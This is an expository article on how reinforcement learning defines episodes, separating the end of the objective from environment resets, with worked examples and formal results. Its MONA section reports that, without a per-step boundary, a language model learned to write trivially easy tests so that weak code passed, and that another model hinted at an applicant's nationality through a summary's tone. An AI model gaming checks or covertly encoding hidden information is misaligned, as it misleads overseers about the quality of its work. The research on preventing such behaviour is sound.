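# Episode boundaries and dependence between episodes in reinforcement learning: formal definitions

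## What an episode is, and the two places its boundary can lie

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical signal called the reward. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a chessboard, a warehouse, or the motors of a robot arm and the table in front of it. Training usually runs in episodes. An episode might be one game or one trip through a maze, after which the agent starts again, often many thousands of times.

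An episode is a stretch of interaction that researchers treat as one unit, and two different events can bring it to an end. The objective can stop counting, so that rewards after that point no longer bear on how good the earlier actions were. Or something can put the environment back to a starting condition. At the end of a chess game both happen at once. With a robot that nobody carries back to its starting place, only the first may happen, and then what the robot did in one episode can shape the next. (A third way to mark off an episode, by the span of behaviour to which training pressure responds, need not agree with either.)

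### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of the interaction between agent and environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto set it out in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). At each time step t the environment is in some state xₜ and the agent takes an action aₜ. One step later the agent receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and the environment is in state xₜ₊₁. The function p(x′, r | x, a) gives the probability of arriving in state x′ with reward r after action a in state x. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this, the Markov property, as a restriction on the state, which has to include everything about the past that affects the future. So anything from one episode that affects the next has to be part of the state.

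One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches when the charge is low, there is some probability that the battery runs flat. Somebody then has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the charge goes back to high.

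A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run of rewards, and that number is the return. For an episode that ends at step T it can be the plain sum of the rewards up to T. More generally it is a discounted sum,

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected return from a state under a given policy is that state's value. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when the interaction never stops. Discounting also favours speed. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the case of a reward of 1 at the end of a task with γ = 0.99: reaching it in 15 steps is worth 0.86, and in 17 steps 0.84. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the literature calls such an agent myopic. Murphy also reads the discount factor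 as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. On that reading a discount is already a soft sort of ending, and one that lies wholly in the objective, since nothing need happen to the environment.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. A robot in a maze, for example, may see a door that looks the same as many others. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case. The environment has a hidden state, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on it. The dynamics are still Markov in the hidden state, but the sequence of observations may not be, so the agent may have to remember earlier observations to work out where it is.

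In episodic training, the environment starts in a state drawn from a start-state distribution, the agent follows its current policy until the episode ends, and a learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy. The next episode starts with a new draw from the same distribution. This draw takes no effort in a simulator, but in robotics, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out, it requires running a hand-written reset routine or having a person put the robot back.

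### Two boundaries in one definition

The usual definitions do not separate the end of the reward sum from the reset of the environment. Sutton and Barto define an episode as ending in a terminal state, where the sum of rewards stops, followed by a reset to a standard starting state or a draw from a standard distribution of starting states. They add that the next episode begins independently of how the previous one ended. Zhao (2020), in *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, states the assumption that "one episode does not affect the environment dynamics of the next". *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) notes that, in the ordinary episodic objective, sampling a start state both starts a new episode and resets the environment.

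Strictly, the state at step t of episode i needs two indices, but Sutton and Barto drop the episode number because they almost never have to distinguish one episode from another. This is harmless if episodes are independent, but the episode number is needed to write down how episode i affects episode i + 1.

An *objective boundary* is a point after which rewards no longer count towards the return of earlier actions. An *environment reset* is an event that redraws the environment's state from a fixed starting distribution, whatever happened before. Either can occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

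| | Objective boundary | No objective boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment reset** | A chess game: one result, then a new board | Several attempts at the same maze, each from a fresh start, with one total score |
| **No environment reset** | A robot with a separate score for each attempt, which begins each attempt where it stopped | Continuous control, such as managing an inventory |

In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, and the starting board of a new game does not depend on the previous game.

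*Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* (Nguyen and Cheng, 2023) formalizes the case of a robot that starts each episode where the last one ended. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, H, and its return counts only the rewards within those steps. The last state of one episode is the first state of the next, unless the robot reaches a state that requires human help, in which case it restarts from a randomly drawn state. The objective therefore has a boundary every H steps, but the state of the environment usually carries over from one episode to the next. *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) describes a physical robot trained in this way. In one of its tasks, each attempt lasts 20 steps and an outside reset comes only every 400, so about nineteen in twenty attempts begin where the previous one ended.

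*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite approach and groups several episodes in one MDP into a *trial*. Each episode begins from a fresh draw of the start state, but the agent's objective is the total discounted reward over the trial. In one task, a maze keeps the same layout and target for the whole trial, so the best plan is to explore efficiently in the first episode and, once the target's location is known, go straight there in later ones. If each episode were scored separately, the exploratory actions in the first episode would get no credit for the rewards they made possible in later episodes. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies the idea to agents built on language models. The return of an action in an early attempt includes rewards from later attempts at the same task, and the reward of the next attempt also trains the agent to write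 the notes it leaves itself between attempts.

For the last cell, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, mention inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management. Nobody can return the customers or the market to an earlier state, and the results matter indefinitely.

### The same reset under two objectives

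Which cell a task belongs to is partly the designer's choice. In pole-balancing, another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole from falling, and the pole goes back to vertical after each fall. The designer can treat each attempt as an episode with a reward of +1 for every step without failure, so that the return is the number of steps until the fall. Or the designer can treat all the attempts as one endless task with a reward of −1 at each failure and 0 otherwise. If the next failure is K steps ahead, it contributes −γᴷ⁻¹ to the return, and all later failures contribute as well. The pole and the reset are the same in both versions, but a fall on the next attempt counts against an action taken on this one only in the endless task.

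Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement learning environments, also distinguishes between two ways an episode can end. Its predecessor reported both with one signal, "done", which meant only that the environment needed resetting. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the maintainers split this signal in two. *Termination* means that the agent has reached a terminal state of the task, where the value of the future is zero. *Truncation* means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, has cut the run short. According to Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for the interface, both require a reset.

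The distinction matters because many algorithms learn from a target of the form "reward now, plus γ times the estimated value of the next state". They should drop the second term after termination but keep it after truncation. In July 2022, the maintainers looked at the top four search results for tutorials on one popular algorithm and found that only one handled this correctly. Truncation does not fit neatly into the table, because the learner still counts reward beyond the boundary, but it uses an estimate of how the interrupted run would have continued, not the rewards that actually come after the reset.

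Resets can also change what an agent learns when the objective has no boundary. Wan and colleagues added random resets to simulated robot tasks that otherwise never reset, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step, without changing the rewards or the other dynamics. On their measure, this improved the final performance of one algorithm, SAC, by nearly 1,400 percent in a swimming task. They traced the poor performance without resets to an angle in the robot's state that could grow without limit. In a representative run, it drifted to about −50 radians within the first million steps, so the agent kept receiving inputs unlike any it had seen. Wrapping the angle to a single turn produced much of the same gain without resets. A reset can therefore help an agent learn by keeping it near familiar states, separately from any role in marking where a score ends.

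### What the reset redraws and what it leaves

Resets can also be partial. In another of Wan and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm has to reach a target, and every 50 steps the simulator picks a new target position but leaves the arm where it is. If we call each 50-step stretch an episode, the arm's state carries over from one episode to the next while the target position is reset.

The letter s will stand for the part that is redrawn from a fixed distribution at the start of each episode, and w for the part that survives from one episode to the next, the *carried state*. The full state is the pair x = (s, w). In the reaching task s is the target position and w the pose of the arm. The textbook episode is the special case in which w is empty, and in a process that never resets it is s that is empty. (Letters vary between authors: Murphy writes w for the whole hidden state of the world.)

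A carried state makes episodes depend on one another, but the agent's actions may not affect that state. In the maze trials, the layout is part of w and links the episodes because they all take place in the same maze, but no action can change it. The arm's pose, by contrast, results from the agent's own movements. *Cross-episode dependence* covers both cases. *Cross-episode influence* is the narrower, causal kind, in which different actions in one episode would have changed the conditions or returns of a later one.

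### The repeated dilemma

A very small environment is enough to show influence of this kind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) adapts one from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the adapted version, a single agent plays against its own previous action.

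Each episode lasts a single step. In episode k the agent chooses aₖ, either cooperate or defect. The carried state wₖ is simply the previous action, aₖ₋₁, and for the first episode a fair coin decides it. The simulator redraws nothing after that, so s is empty. (Krueger and colleagues call the previous action s; it is w here.) The agent observes nothing, which makes the environment a POMDP with an empty observation, and a policy without memory comes down to one number, the probability of defecting. The reward is 1 if the previous action was to cooperate, minus 1/2 if the present action is to cooperate, minus a further 1/2 in every case:

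| | Present action: defect | Present action: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous action: defect** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Previous action: cooperate** | 1/2 | 0 |

Within an episode, the previous action has already fixed which row the agent is in. The agent cannot tell which row it is, but defecting earns 1/2 more in either. The present action also selects the row for the next episode, and the reward in the lower row is 1 higher than in the upper row whatever the agent then does. Cooperating therefore lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1.

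Over ten episodes, the first of which follows a defection, an agent that always defects gets a total reward of −5. An agent that always cooperates gets −1 in total, because it gets −1 in the first episode and 0 in each of the other nine. The best possible total is −1/2, which comes from cooperating nine times and then defecting in the last episode, when there is no later reward to improve.

Krueger and colleagues set the size of the conflict with a parameter β, the effect of cooperating on the present reward, which is −1/2 here. The dilemma exists only when β is between −1 and 0. At 0, cooperating has no effect on the present reward, and above 0 it raises that reward, so even a myopic agent has reason to cooperate. Below −1, the immediate loss exceeds the later benefit, so defecting is best even over a long sequence.

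It also depends on the missing reset. If a fair coin chose w afresh before every episode, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so cooperation would be worse however the episodes were added up. When w carries over, the better action depends on where the objective boundary lies. Cooperating is better in every episode but the last if the objective is the total over a long sequence, but if the objective stops after each step, defecting is better in every episode, given that episode's starting conditions. Krueger and colleagues designed the environment for this second case, to test whether learning algorithms with a myopic objective learn to defect. Even in this case, it is awkward to call defection the better policy. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 in each episode after the first, while one that always cooperates earns 0 in each, even though the defecting agent could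 never have raised its reward in the current episode by cooperating.

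## Ending an episode in the objective while the environment runs on

In the repeated dilemma, each episode ends after one step, although nothing in the environment marks the end. The textbook definition cannot express this because it ends episodes at terminal states, which are part of the environment. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) avoids this problem by describing the environment and the task separately.

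### The environment and the task

In White's scheme, the environment consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities. A task is defined on top of the environment and consists of a set of policies, a reward function, a discount function, and an interest function that weights each state by how much performance from that state matters. Two robots in the same office can therefore share an environment but have different tasks, one to reach the kitchen and the other to reach the conference room.

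The discount function is what ends episodes. The usual discount factor is a single number, but White lets it depend on the transition, so that γ(x, a, x′) is the discount on the step from state x to state x′ by action a. It can be anything from 0 to 1. If γₜ₊₁ stands for the discount on the step from time t to time t + 1, the return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₁Rₜ₊₂ + γₜ₊₁γₜ₊₂Rₜ₊₃ + …

This is the ordinary discounted sum if every transition has the same discount. If one transition has a discount of 0, every later reward is multiplied by 0, but the reward for that transition still counts. The discount doesn't change the probability of moving to x′, and the agent continues acting from there.

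Because the boundary belongs to the task, one stream of experience can have several sets of boundaries at once. One of White's examples is the option, a sub-policy that an agent can start in certain states and that stops with probability β(x′) on reaching state x′. This is a task with a discount of 1 − β(x′) and an interest of 1 in the states where the option can start. When the option stops, the agent stays where it is and another policy takes over. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) points out that the agent may be learning an option whose objective ends in an environment that never does.

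### The chain world

White's smallest example is a chain of three states, 1, 2 and 3. The agent can go left or right, and each step has a reward of −1. Going right from state 3 completes the task, and the next episode starts in state 1. There is no other discounting, so for a policy that always goes right the values of the three states are −3, −2 and −1.

The classical way to write the ending is to add an absorbing state after state 3. The agent never leaves this added state, and every reward there is 0. This gives the right return, but the model never has a second episode, so in practice code outside the model has to move the agent back to state 1. A transition-based discount makes the extra state unnecessary. Going right from state 3 is then an ordinary transition to state 1, with γ(3, right, 1) = 0. The values are still −3, −2 and −1, and the model now includes the start of the next episode.

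Learning algorithms need only a small change. At the boundary γ is 0, so the learning target for state 3 is just the reward of −1, without the estimated value of the next state. Some algorithms also keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states that is used to assign them credit for new rewards. These algorithms multiply the trace by the same discount, which resets it to zero at the boundary, so states in the old episode get no credit for rewards in the new one.

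An older approach attaches the discount to the state the agent enters. In the chain this gives wrong values, because no state is entered only at the end of an episode. The agent enters state 3 one step before the end, and it can enter state 1 by finishing the episode or by going back from state 2. The table gives the value of taking one action and always going right afterwards.

| Action | Correct value | Discount of 0 on arriving in state 3 | Discount of 0 on arriving in state 1 |
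|---|---|---|---|
| Right from state 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| Right from state 2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Right from state 3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Left from state 2 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

In the last column, going left from state 2 looks better than going right, because it seems to end the episode after one step. An agent that acted on these values would move back and forth between states 1 and 2 and never finish.

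State-based discounting works if the agent passes through an added fourth state, with a discount of 0, on its way from state 3 to state 1. White proves that this repair is always possible, but in the worst case it requires an extra state for every combination of state, action and next state. Two tasks with different boundaries then need different sets of states, so the environment is no longer separate from the task.

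### Hard and soft termination

White calls a discount of 0 at the boundary *hard termination*. In *soft termination* the discount there is small but positive, so later rewards still count a little. A simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid shows the difference. The taxi must pick up a passenger at one platform and drop them at another. Each step gives a reward of −1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, which gives 0. Turning right adds a penalty of 0.05, turning left 0.1 and going backwards 0.2, and these penalties double when the passenger is in the car.

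White put a boundary at the pickup. With hard termination, the taxi took the route to the passenger that needed the least turning, and then had to make more left turns on the way to the destination. Its total reward for the whole trip was −8. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, it turned more on the way there but left in a better direction, and the total was −7.7. Both routes have eight moves, so the difference comes from the turns. (White's listed costs do not add up exactly to either total, so the order of the two routes is more reliable than the size of the gap.)

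The first taxi's behavior was correct under its objective, which ended at the pickup. The direction the car faced at that moment was a carried state, and its negative effect came after the episode boundary.

White also tried attaching the discount of 0 to the state of being at the pickup platform with the passenger in the car. The taxi then never delivered a passenger. It drove one square away and turned back, because arriving at the platform again cut off all future negative rewards and so seemed to give a higher return than driving to the destination. This is the same error as going left from state 2 in the chain.

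If an objective discounts gains and losses after an episode boundary instead of ignoring them, the best action depends on both their size and the discount factor. In the repeated dilemma, cooperating loses 1/2 now and gains 1 later, but a discount factor of ε between episodes reduces the later gain to ε. Cooperating is therefore better only when ε is above 1/2, so at ε = 0.1 defecting is still better.

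### When a return per episode is well defined

None of this requires a reset. Take a process that never resets but has a discount of 0 on some transitions, and let x be the full state just after one of those transitions. The policy and the transition probabilities determine the probability of each trajectory from x to the next zero-discount transition. They therefore determine the expected return from x, v(x), which by the Markov property does not depend on how the process reached x.

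The agent still has to reach the next boundary. In the chain, an agent that always goes left never finishes, and its penalties add up without limit. White's proof that values are finite assumes that the policy keeps returning to every state and sometimes takes a transition with a discount below 1. Future rewards are then discounted enough for their sum to converge.

This gives one number for each state, but not yet one number for the policy. One policy may have the higher return from some states and a second policy from others. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, discuss this problem for discounted tasks that never end. If the agent can choose its action separately in every state, there is always a policy that is best from all states at once. But a neural network usually cannot represent every policy, and among those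 it can represent there may be none that is best everywhere. A single score needs a weight μ(x) for each starting state:

J(π) = Σₓ μ(x) v(x)

where v is the value under policy π and the weights add up to 1. On a process that never resets, then, the return per episode is well defined for each state at the boundary, but the score of a policy is defined only once someone has also specified a start-state distribution.

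If there are resets, μ is the distribution they draw from. Without resets, one candidate is the distribution of the very first state, but Naik and colleagues object that a long-running process may never return to that state or anything like it. The designer can also choose how much weight to give each state. Graves and colleagues weight each state by its interest multiplied by how often the data-gathering policy visits it, and with a suitable interest function this reproduces the usual start-state score. Naik and colleagues argue that choosing the weights arbitrarily amounts to evaluating the agent on a different process, with the same transitions but another start-state distribution.

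The repeated dilemma shows why the choice matters. Suppose the policy defects with probability p, and let q be the probability that the previous action was to cooperate. The expected return of an episode is p/2 after cooperation and p/2 − 1 after defection, so the score is

q − 1 + p/2

For any fixed q, defecting is the best policy. But q describes the state carried over between episodes, and without resets it depends on how the agent has been acting. If q is set to the long-run share of cooperation under the policy being evaluated, the ranking of policies reverses and cooperating is best.

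### Time limits in training

Time limits often do the opposite, resetting the environment although the task has not ended. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish two cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

In the first case, the limit is part of the task and nothing after it counts. One of Pardo and colleagues' examples has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. With a limit of T steps, the best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump, so that the penalties for being in B fall after the limit. An agent can only do this if it knows how much time is left, so the remaining time must be part of the state. Pardo and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With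 a limit of 300 steps and access to the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which gained some distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued.

In the second case, the task goes on indefinitely and the time limit exists only to give the learner experience of many different states. The value of a state at time t is then the expected discounted reward up to the limit T, plus γᵀ⁻ᵗ times the value of the state at T. The learner can't observe the second part because the run stops at T, so it has to use its own estimate. Using an estimate of later value this way is called bootstrapping, and Pardo and colleagues call it partial-episode bootstrapping when it is done at a time limit.

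Pardo and colleagues compared the two objectives in a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and every run stopped after three steps. An agent that was given the remaining time and treated the limit as the end went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed put. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the larger reward, which is right if there is no real limit. A third agent treated the limit as the end but was not given the remaining time, and it set off for the nearest goal even when it could not reach it. In the robot task, an agent that bootstrapped learned from runs of 200 steps to keep hopping for at least a million. Bootstrapping depends on good value estimates, however. If every run starts in the same place, the agent may never get far enough to learn the values of later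 states, so they recommend varying the starting states.

A special discount on the reset transition cannot achieve the same result. When a limit interrupts a run, the learner needs the value of the state where the run stopped, but the reset leads from that state to a new starting state. A discount of 0 leaves out the rest of the task, and a positive discount counts the value of the new starting state, which has nothing to do with the interrupted run. Pardo and colleagues' learner therefore never treats the reset as a transition, which they give as one of the differences between their method and White's.

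This is why Gymnasium distinguishes termination from truncation. The Farama Foundation counts reaching a fixed time limit as termination if the limit is built into the task. The maintainers considered having the environment return a discount at each step, as Google's TF-Agents library does. They decided against it partly because Gymnasium is meant to supply only environments and leave the method of solving them to the user. They also worried that old code would keep running under the new interface, making it hard to tell who had corrected the error. In TF-Agents, the function *tf_agents.trajectories.truncation* marks a step as the last of its episode but leaves the discount at 1 by default, so the end of the run is recorded separately from the end of the objective.

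When many copies of an environment run in parallel, the software may automatically reset one within the same step that ends its episode, so the observation the learner receives already belongs to the new episode. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* explains that Gymnasium then supplies the old episode's last observation separately, and a learner that bootstraps must use that one. *The Value of Autoresetting* adds that algorithms that pass credit backwards through a run must still not pass it across the reset.

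### A boundary after every step

Some designers put the boundary very close on purpose. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer did not want, and it can take several steps, with an early action preparing a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to prevent this by "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state xᵢ the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

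rᴵ(xᵢ, a) + rᴬ(xᵢ, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Later rewards do not appear in the objective, which is equivalent to a discount of 0 on every transition. The environment does not reset, so the action still affects the next state, and the agent continues from there.

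In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was scored by running those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that poor code would pass. With a boundary between the two steps, the tests still affected the second step in the same way, but training did not credit the choice of tests with the reward for the code, and the model did not learn to write easy tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

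A second experiment used a small grid where the agent must push a box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rebuilt the experiment with code that splits runs of up to 50 steps into shorter sub-episodes for learning, while the environment keeps running. In the original results, which Heath re-examined, the rate of reward hacking was 91.5 percent with ordinary training and 0 with MONA.

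The approval term can make up for the later rewards that the boundary cuts off. In the repeated dilemma, an approval of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting makes cooperation better by 1/2, even though each step is still scored separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if the approval equals the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy, the myopic agent learns a policy that is optimal over the whole task. As in bootstrapping, the reward is added to an estimate of what comes later, but here the overseer provides the estimate.

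The way the overseer makes that estimate matters. In another task, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a frozen model's subsequent loan decision, the first model learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of its summary. The objective still ended after one step, but the reward for that step now depended on what happened afterwards. If the overseer uses the actual later rewards, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

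When approval is too weak, the agent can avoid reward hacking and still fail to do what the designers intended. Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with approval learned from examples. In the best run there was no reward hacking, but the agent showed the intended behavior only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval. Heath attributes this to insufficient optimization, as training ran for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

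The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could take into account. A long message can therefore be a single step, and the boundary does not prevent reward hacking within it. In another version they describe, each action counts the rewards of the next M steps, followed by an approval term. This horizon moves along with the agent, so rewards no longer stop counting at the same point for all earlier actions. A longer horizon usually brings a higher total reward, but they give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

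## Treating resets as ordinary steps of one endless process

White's model of the chain world already included the start of the next episode. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) does the same for episodic tasks in general and works out how the resulting endless process behaves in the long run.

### The decision environment and the learning environment

Huang distinguishes two environments that usually share one name. The *decision environment* is the task, such as one game of chess, which terminates after finitely many steps. The *learning environment* is the endless loop of such games in which the agent trains. Researchers have mostly written down only the decision environment, although all the training data come from the learning environment.

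In the learning environment, the agent spends one ordinary time step in a terminal state and receives that state's reward, so a win and a loss can be two terminal states with different rewards. Its action there has no effect, and the next state is the first of a new episode.

Huang defines an episodic learning process by two conditions. Let P(x, a) be the probability distribution over the next state after action a in state x.

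*Homogeneity* means that all terminal states lead into the next episode with the same probabilities, whatever the action:

P(x, a) = P(x′, a′) for all terminal states x and x′ and all actions a and a′

*Finiteness* means that under every policy π, episodes end with probability 1 and have a finite average length:

L(π) < ∞

where L(π) is the expected number of steps from one terminal state to the next.

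Huang requires the possible starting states to satisfy the first equation, then defines a terminal state as any state with the same transition probabilities as those starting states. Whether a state is terminal therefore depends on what follows it, not on how the designer labels it.

A time limit guarantees that episodes are finite. Pole-balancing without a time limit fails the condition because a good enough policy might keep the pole up forever, and one such policy is enough to violate it. Tasks in which the agent decides when to reset also fail, because one possible policy is never to reset.

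*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025), which studies how to update a policy without making it worse, uses a close variant with an explicit reset state. This state gives no reward, every policy reaches it with probability 1, and every action from it leads back to a fixed initial state. Reaching the reset state with probability 1 is a weaker condition than having a finite average episode length. For example, an episode that lasts 2 steps with probability 1/2, 4 steps with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on is certain to end, but each possible length adds 1 to the average, which is therefore infinite. This cannot happen with finitely many states and a policy that depends only on the current state. But *Deep SPI* also allows infinitely many states, and in that case the results below still require Huang's condition.

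Their definition also does not fix the objective. By default, the value of a state includes discounted rewards from after the reset, but they also give a version of the value function that excludes those rewards.

### The stationary distribution

A stationary distribution assigns each state x a probability ρ(x) that stays the same after another step of the process. Work on continuing tasks usually assumes that each policy has exactly one stationary distribution. Huang proves this for episodic learning processes (Theorem 1).

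The proof first shows that the process can get from any state the policy ever visits to any other such state. The current episode ends, and because all terminal states have the same transition probabilities, the other state can come up in the next episode. The proof then shows that the average time to return to a state is finite. If a state comes up in an episode with probability α, the process needs 1/α episodes on average to reach it again, or an average of at most L(π)/α steps. By a standard theorem on Markov chains, these two facts imply a unique stationary distribution, in which ρ(x) is 1 divided by the average return time to x.

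Both steps use homogeneity. If a robot could break a door in one episode and find it still broken in the next, the states with a working door might never come back.

The older model with an absorbing state also has a stationary distribution, but it is useless because it assigns probability 1 to the absorbing state under every policy.

### Why convergence needs varied episode lengths

A process can have a stationary distribution without converging to it. If every episode lasts exactly four steps, the process is certain to be at a boundary at step 400 and one step into an episode at step 401. Averaged over time, each position in the episode takes up a quarter of the steps, but the distribution at each step keeps cycling and never converges.

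Huang proves that the state distribution settles if two of the possible episode lengths have no common factor greater than 1, such as 2 and 3. Lengths of 2 and 4 alone are not enough, because every boundary then falls on an even step. In tests on simulated robots, the distribution settled within about two average episode lengths for a one-legged hopper and took about 24 for a humanoid. It never settled for a running robot called HalfCheetah, whose episodes all last 1,000 steps.

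Huang remedies this by adding a *null state*. At the start of each episode, with some probability ε, the process makes a one-step detour through this state, which has no reward and no discount. Every episode of length n then has a counterpart of length n + 1, so the possible episode lengths have no common factor above 1. The detour changes neither the return of any policy nor the relative frequencies of the other states. The real environment can stay as it is, because a program can insert the detours into recorded data by renumbering the time steps.

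With only one short pause per episode, the process may mix slowly. Huang therefore also tried letting it stay in the null state with probability 1 − 1/L(π) at each step. The humanoid and HalfCheetah then settled within about three average episode lengths, but about half of all time steps were spent in the null state.

The same problem affects current robotics training, in which thousands of simulated copies of an environment run in parallel and the learner updates its policy after a few steps from each. In *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) examined what happens when all the copies reset together. In a cube-stacking task with 100-step episodes and 25 steps per update, the fifth batch of data closely resembled the first because all the copies had just restarted. They propose starting the copies at different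 points in the episode. Each copy is still periodic, but the combined data change much less from one batch to the next.

This raised the final reward in the cube task from 0.47 to 0.70 with four steps per update, but made no difference with sixteen. It also made little difference for a walking humanoid. Bharthulwar and colleagues attribute the humanoid result partly to falls at unpredictable times, which already vary the episode lengths.

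### Return per episode and reward per step

The stationary distribution gives each policy an average reward per step, r̄(π). Huang's Theorem 4 links it to the return per episode, J(π):

J(π) = r̄(π) · L(π)

To derive this, let γ(x) be 0 for terminal states and 1 for all others, so that the value v(x) is the expected reward from x to the end of the episode. (White argues against attaching discounts to states, but here the process enters a terminal state only at a boundary, so the errors of the chain world do not arise.) If x′ is the next state and R(x′) its reward, then

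v(x) = E[R(x′) + γ(x′)v(x′)]

Averaging both sides over the stationary distribution cancels the values of all non-terminal states, because x and x′ have the same distribution. This leaves r̄(π) equal to J(π) times the share of steps spent in terminal states. Each episode has one such step, so this share is 1/L(π).

Suppose policy A's episodes last 2 or 4 steps with equal probability and always return 3. The average length is 3 steps, so the average reward is 1 per step. Averaging the per-episode rates, 3/2 and 3/4, would give 9/8, which is too high because it weights both lengths equally even though the short episodes take up half as many steps. Policy B returns 4 in episodes of 8 steps.

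| | Return per episode | Average length | Reward per step | Total over 2,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2,400 |
| **Policy B** | 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 1,200 |

B earns more reward per episode, but A earns more per step. B is therefore better when the number of episodes is fixed, as in a tournament of ten games. When the total time is fixed, A is better because finishing early lets it start another episode. An objective that stops at the reset does not count the reward from that next episode.

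Wan and colleagues found such differences in simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. A robot about to fall went back to its starting state and received a penalty of 10. They trained each algorithm once on all rewards and once only on rewards up to the reset, then ran the resulting policies for 10,000 steps. With the algorithm SAC, the humanoid trained on all rewards earned 8.01 per step and was reset 163.5 times on average. The one trained only on rewards up to the reset earned 6.16 per step and was reset 1.4 times. By Theorem 4, the first humanoid's return per episode was about 490 and the second's was very roughly 44,000. Training on all rewards gave the higher reward per step in most of their comparisons.

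The designer can also treat the reset as a step that carries a penalty. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, the number of resets for the same algorithm and robot fell from about 215 to about 2, while the reward per step, excluding the penalty, hardly changed.

The two measures rank policies the same way if every policy has the same average episode length. This holds when a reset occurs with probability 1 − γ at every step, whatever the agent does. The average length is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses such resets to turn a discounted problem into an average-reward problem. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards between resets equals the discounted return of the process without resets, and the average reward per step is 1 − γ times that return. Murphy's interpretation of the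 discount factor as a chance of ending is exact here, though the ending now happens in the environment.

Episode length also matters during learning. Many algorithms use data from single steps to estimate how a small change in the policy would alter J(π). The exact formula contains the factor L(π) − 1, which algorithms often leave out as if it were constant. But in Huang's test on the hopper, the average episode length grew sevenfold over about 100 updates. Leaving out the factor changes the size of an update but not its direction.

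### Homogeneity as a condition of independence

By the Markov property, the next episode can depend on earlier ones only through the terminal state and the action taken there. Homogeneity rules out this dependence. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, episodes are then independent and identically distributed. They can still depend on each other if the agent remembers earlier episodes or if learning changes its policy between them.

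A state carried between episodes breaks homogeneity. If one episode ends with w = 1 and another with w = 2, the next episodes begin with different values of w, so the two final states have different transition probabilities. This applies even to the fixed layout in the maze trials. Homogeneity therefore excludes all dependence between episodes, including dependence without influence. It can also fail because of how the state is described, since including a counter of completed episodes in the state breaks it even if nothing else depends on the count.

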